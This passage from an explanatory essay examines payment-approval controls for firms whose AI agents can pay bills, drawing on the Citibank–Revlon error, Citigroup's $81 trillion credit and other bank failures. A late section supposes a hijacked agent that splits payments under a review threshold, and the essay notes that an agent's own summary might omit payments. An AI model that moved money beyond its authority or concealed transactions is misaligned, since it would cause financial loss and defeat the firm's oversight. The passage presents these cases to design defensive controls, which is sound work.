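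Firms that use agents can easily leave open a second payment route that bypasses the gate. A gate might control the agent's payment tool while a company card number sits in a shared document, or while an old software key still works for sending instructions to the bank. Before relying on a gate, a firm should list every card, login and key that can move money from the account, then test whether each one can make a small payment without approval. It should repeat the test whenever it connects a new service.

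Daily reconciliation would catch a payment that bypassed approval, because the bank statement would show money leaving with no matching approval. It is less useful for a promise to pay later, like the Mumbai letters, because no money leaves the account until the promise falls due. If an agent can sign contracts, place orders or guarantee debts, those actions need approval too.

### Three reviewers and Citibank's Revlon payment

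On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent almost $900 million. Citibank handled payments on the loan for Revlon, but most of this money was Citibank's own.

The trial court found that some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Citibank's loan software could not easily pay them while leaving the rest of the loan in place. The usual solution was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, but direct the principal (the sum originally lent) to an internal Citibank account so that the lenders would receive only their interest.

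To keep the principal inside the bank, the user had to select three options, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", and enter the internal account in each. The employee who prepared the payment filled in only "principal". A second employee checked the entry, and a senior manager gave the final approval. All three believed that option was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount, and the reviewers expected the interest to leave anyway.

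Adding reviewers helped little because all three misunderstood the screen in the same way, an extreme case of correlated errors. They could have read every field carefully and still approved the payment. An employee noticed the mistake the next day, and Citibank asked the lenders to return the money.

Lenders who had received about $385 million of Citibank's mistaken payment agreed to return it, but a group of investment managers kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021, the trial court ruled that the managers could keep the money under a New York doctrine that sometimes protects a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a real debt. In September 2022, more than two years after the payment, an appeals court overturned that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) and described the mistake as "a ministerial error" in operating a computer program.

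A signature tied to the payment would not have helped on its own, because the three reviewers would have signed the same screen they had misunderstood. A trusted device might have helped if it had ignored the loan software's labels and shown the transaction's effect in one line, such as "$894 million will leave Citibank for Revlon's lenders". Each reviewer expected about $7.8 million to leave, so at least one of them would probably have stopped the payment.

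Ordinary code could also have caught the error without relying on anyone to understand the screen. Revlon had not given Citibank the money to repay the loan, so a rule comparing payments made for a client with funds received from that client would have blocked the transfer. An agent that pays bills for customers needs the same rule.

### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made a much larger mistake in April 2024 but lost no money. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reconstructs the event from an internal account and people familiar with it.

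In mid-March, a sanctions filter stopped four payments totalling $280 for a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official assigned to check the entry also missed the error, and the bank approved a credit of $81 trillion for processing the next morning.

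A third employee noticed a problem with Citigroup's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left the bank. Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. That is plausible for a sum no bank could pay, but the same controls might not have stopped an error that turned $280 into $280,000.

The third employee caught the mistake partly because they were looking at the balances, where it was larger than everything around it. The first two were looking at a form with an unfamiliar layout, where the extra row of zeros was just one detail.

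Whether a signature would have helped depends on when the signers gave it. If two people had approved the original $280 and the system had checked the final entry against their approval, the mismatch would have stopped the credit. If they had signed only after the employee retyped the payment, they would have been approving $81 trillion and would have stopped it only if they noticed the error. A firm should therefore ask for approval of the original request and keep that approval attached when a payment moves to a backup system. If someone has to re-enter the payment, the new entry should match the approved one or go back to the signers.

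Automation would have helped as well. Citigroup said the episode showed why it needed to remove manual processes, and an agent that copied the amount directly would not have left the zeros in place. But agents also make unit errors, so the gate should reject impossible amounts before anyone sees them. The firm could set the limit at the account balance, since a payment above that cannot be right.

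### The causes compared

| Case | Main cause | What exposed or stopped it | Would a bound signature on a trusted device have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | No real separation | Leeson fled and the bank found the hidden account | No. London would have signed accurate transfers made for a false purpose |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Borrowed access | Formatting and sanctions checks in New York, and a misspelling noticed in Sri Lanka | Probably, if the New York Fed had checked the signatures |
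| Punjab National Bank, 2018 | A route around the control, with borrowed access | New officials asked for a deposit | Only if SWIFT or the lenders had rejected unsigned letters, and colleagues had refused to help |
| Citibank and Revlon, 2020 | Shared misunderstanding | An employee noticed the next day | Not by the signature alone, but a plain statement of the money leaving might have |
| Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, 2024 | An error that two people overlooked on a confusing screen | A third employee saw the account balances | Yes, if the signers had approved the original $280 and the system had compared the amounts |

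The Bangladesh Bank theft is the strongest case for the co-signature gate. It depended on orders that no employee had approved, and checking a signature in New York would have tested for that approval. The two Citigroup mistakes support using clear screens and comparisons by fixed rules. Barings and Punjab National Bank show that a firm also has to control its records and the other routes to its money.

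People with different information from the approver's found most of these problems. The Sri Lankan bank looked at the payee's name, the new officials in Mumbai looked for a deposit, and the third Citigroup employee looked at balances. None of them repeated the approver's check, so these cases support adding a separate reconciliation more than adding another signer who sees the same approval card.

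Most of these discoveries came after the bank had sent the money or promised to pay. Late discovery works well when somebody can reverse the payment, as at Citigroup, and fairly well when the recipient is honest, as in Sri Lanka. It would have recovered nothing from a blockchain payment to a thief.

### What the public record leaves out

These five cases cannot show how often maker-checker controls work. A failure can lead to a lawsuit or an inquiry, but when a checker spots a wrong account number and sends the payment back, nobody outside the bank hears about it.

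Suppose one bank faces 1,000 bad payments in a year and stops 990, while another faces 20 and stops ten. Both let ten through, so they look equally bad from outside, even though the first bank's control catches 99% of bad payments and the second's catches only 50%. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how many bad payments each bank stopped.

Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so even large errors can stay private. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses of that size were unusual in the US industry, but there are no complete public figures to test that view.

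The reason a case became public also affects what people know about it. The Revlon payment is well documented because some lenders refused to return the money and Citibank's employees had to explain their actions in court. If all the lenders had returned it that week, the three options on the screen might never have become public. The $81 trillion credit became public because someone gave the details to a newspaper. Small frauds by two colleagues are probably under-represented because a firm may prefer to dismiss the employees quietly, so the public cases are a poor guide to how often signers collude.

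Several facts about Bangladesh Bank remain in dispute. The bank's complaint is one side's account, and the bank has a strong reason to emphasise others' faults. The New York Fed told Bentley that its procedures had no problems and has said that customers and SWIFT are mainly responsible for preventing unauthorized transfers. A Dhaka court ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025 (*Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC*, 2025), but the New York case was still open the following spring. In that case, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2026), the judge sealed minutes of an RCBC board meeting and letters from the Philippine central bank about its investigation, so the public may never see the best evidence on why the hold was lifted.

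The missing safeguards look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. A rule that stopped every payment with a misspelled name or a row of zeros would also stop honest payments with harmless typing errors. The table's claims about what a signature would have prevented are reasoned guesses, since no bank tested the same events under a different control.

A firm can avoid part of this problem by recording its own near misses. For each bad request, it should note the amount, the cause, who or what caught it, and whether anyone had already approved it. After a year, the firm may find that its payee-name check catches most errors and its second signer very few, or the reverse. The record won't include bad payments that nobody has found, so planted tests remain useful.

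### Faster than a clerk

Payments in the bank cases were also sent more slowly than an AI agent could send them. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank took 95 minutes to send their first 36 orders, about two and a half minutes each. An agent connected to a payment service could send 36 requests in a few seconds. A delay that limited the damage when a clerk typed every payment might therefore allow a much larger loss when an agent sends them.

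Suppose a hijacked agent sends one $9,500 payment every second, each below the $10,000 review threshold, and the firm notices after 90 minutes, as Citigroup did. By then the agent has made 5,400 payments totalling $51.3 million, if the account holds that much. If the firm caps its total unreviewed payments at $150,000, the agent can make only 15 before the gate sends the next one to a person. The loss is then at most $142,500, however quickly the agent pays.

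Speed can also help the firm. Leeson had time to hide his losses between reports, and the Mumbai letters stayed out of the ledger for years. Software can compare every payment with its approval as soon as the bank reports it, and freeze the agent at the first mismatch. This might leave enough time to ask the receiving bank to hold a transfer, and if the payment was made on a blockchain, the freeze would at least stop the next payment.

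The fraud in Mumbai came to light because new people took over the job. Many banks make employees in sensitive posts take at least a week or two of leave so that someone else has to do their work. An AI agent can stay in the same job indefinitely without such a handover, so a firm could periodically give the agent's open invoices and supplier list to a person who has not worked with it. That person should start from the suppliers' own statements, because a summary written by the agent could leave out the same payments as its books.
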